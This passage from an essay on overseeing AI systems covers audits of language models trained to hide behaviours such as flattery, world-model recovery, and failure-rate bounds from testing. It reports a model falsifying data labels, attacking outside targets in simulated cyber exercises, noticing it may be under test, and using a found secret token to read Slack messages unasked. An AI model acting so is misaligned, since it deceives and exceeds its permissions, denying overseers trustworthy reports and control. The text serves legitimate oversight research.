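Researchers also have to know which property to train a probe on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors that didn't know what they were looking for. The team made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained each version not to admit its behaviour. An AI auditor then investigated each version and made ten guesses about what the behaviour was.

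In ordinary conversation, the auditor included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the suspect version to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations did less well, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of versions and making little difference on another. One of these, meant to steer the models towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might use the same tools better.

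How a version had acquired its behaviour made a large difference to the audit. Some had learned it from documents that described it, and the best tool exposed more than 80% of these. Those that had learned it from example conversations were harder to audit, and the tool's advantage largely disappeared when they had also been given the more effective training against confession. Dreyfus would probably not have been surprised. A model that has read a description of its behaviour may repeat that description, whereas one that learned by practice may have no description to repeat.

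### Inferring what an agent expects

Richens and colleagues' method recovers a world model from an agent's choices, so it works even if the agent writes nothing and its weights are private. The method requires the agent to be competent and to pursue the goals it is given, but it doesn't depend on how the agent stores what it has learned.

The method becomes more useful for oversight if we instead assume that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, but not necessarily in the real environment. Richens and colleagues point out that the same questions then recover that model, including its mistakes. For example, when models attacked real companies during supposed simulations, it would have helped overseers to know what those models predicted their actions would do.

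The cost depends on how precise the answer has to be. For the hospital robot whose door opens on 30% of pushes, Lu and colleagues would ask for a choice between exactly *r* openings in *n* pushes and exactly *r* + 1. They repeat the question for every *r* from 0 to *n* − 1, so each probability takes *n* questions. With 100 pushes, a perfect robot first prefers the smaller number at *r* = 30, which gives an estimate of 30.5/101, or 30.2%. For a robot with failure rate δ below one half, the error is at most

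1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

where *P* is the true probability. If δ is 1%, that is about 0.7 percentage points for the door. For the accident that spills drinks on 1% of pushes, it is about 0.5 points, which is half the size of the risk itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes goals with nearly 570 pushes, far fewer than under the 2025 bound.

The independent estimate needed for certification is expensive too. Measuring a 1% accident rate to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 observed pushes.

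A complete model is impractical for most real systems. Even the 625-square maze would take almost 1.6 million questions if each of the five moves could end in about five places.

Lu and colleagues would certify only the steps on which most tasks depend, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. An overseer could check that a shopping agent can predict what the "confirm" button does and leave most of the website uncertified. This is sensible if people know in advance which steps are dangerous. But the method can't help with agents that look only one step ahead, such as Brooks's simplest robots.

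### What 3,000 clean runs show

Testing requires no theory of what is inside the system. An overseer runs it many times in conditions like those it will meet in use and counts the failures. If it fails in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent runs is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If the failure rate is *p* = 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* = 3,000 runs is about 5%. An overseer who has seen 3,000 runs without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. This limit is roughly 3/*N*, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

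The runs also have to be independent. If the system always fails in some situations and never in others, repeating a situation adds no information. Testers who run 30 situations 100 times each and see no failures in the 3,000 runs have then shown only that the system fails in fewer than about 10% of situations.

OpenAI came closer to real conditions by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge comparing Astra's simulated runs with the originals mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

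A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It never gave either model its highest rating, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. From that absence, we can estimate that such actions should occur in fewer than about 55 of every million similar tasks. If the monitor recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to about 110. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the runs, so it might behave differently in real use.

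### When to test again

An upper limit on the failure rate from a test holds only for conditions like those in the test. OpenAI's system card includes an example from Apollo Research, an outside testing group. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When a few sentences in the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Those 20,000 runs put the failure rate below 0.015% with the explanation, but the same network's rate without it was 0.17%, more than ten times as high.

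British testers found a larger difference in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. It often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the testers don't know how well these rates would apply to real systems.

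This is why people have to retest a situated system when its surroundings change, even if nobody has touched its weights. New surroundings give it new things to respond to, and new tools or permissions let it take new actions. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and, without asking, used it to read Slack messages. No test in which Astra couldn't open those settings would have caught this. New teammates can also change a system's behavior. Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

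Nobody can test every combination of tools, instructions and other agents. Ten optional tools, each on or off, give 1,024 configurations, and running each one 3,000 times would take about three million runs, even with the same instructions and other agents throughout. Developers can make testing manageable by allowing only a few configurations and treating any other as untested. External limits such as safety filters also help, because they reduce the number of things that can go wrong in untested conditions.

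### Where each view would direct an overseer

The five views give overseers different work to do, and different evidence would count against each of them.

| View | What it asks of an overseer | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety must come from limits around the system | Build limits that hold whatever the system does, and check that stopping is safe | Systems without such limits prove just as safe in unfamiliar conditions, or limits loose enough to leave a system useful let most of the harm through |
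| Systems without a living body are not the agents that risk arguments assume | Watch the people who build and use the system more than the system's supposed aims | A system without a body keeps pursuing an outcome nobody gave it, in many surroundings and against people's efforts to stop it |
| AI is unsafe because it lacks bodily self-regulation | Give the system internal variables to regulate, then test whether it becomes more careful and still accepts shutdown | Self-regulating systems are no more careful than others, or resist correction more |
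| Safe systems need an explicit world model | Inspect the predictions and guardrails before the system acts, and compare the predictions with what happens | Systems that plan with such a model cause as much harm as comparable systems without one, because planning exploits the model's errors |
| Any general agent already contains a world model | Recover the model from the agent's choices and certify the steps that matter most | Within its assumptions, only an error in the proof; as a guide to real systems, broadly capable agents whose choices yield no accurate model |
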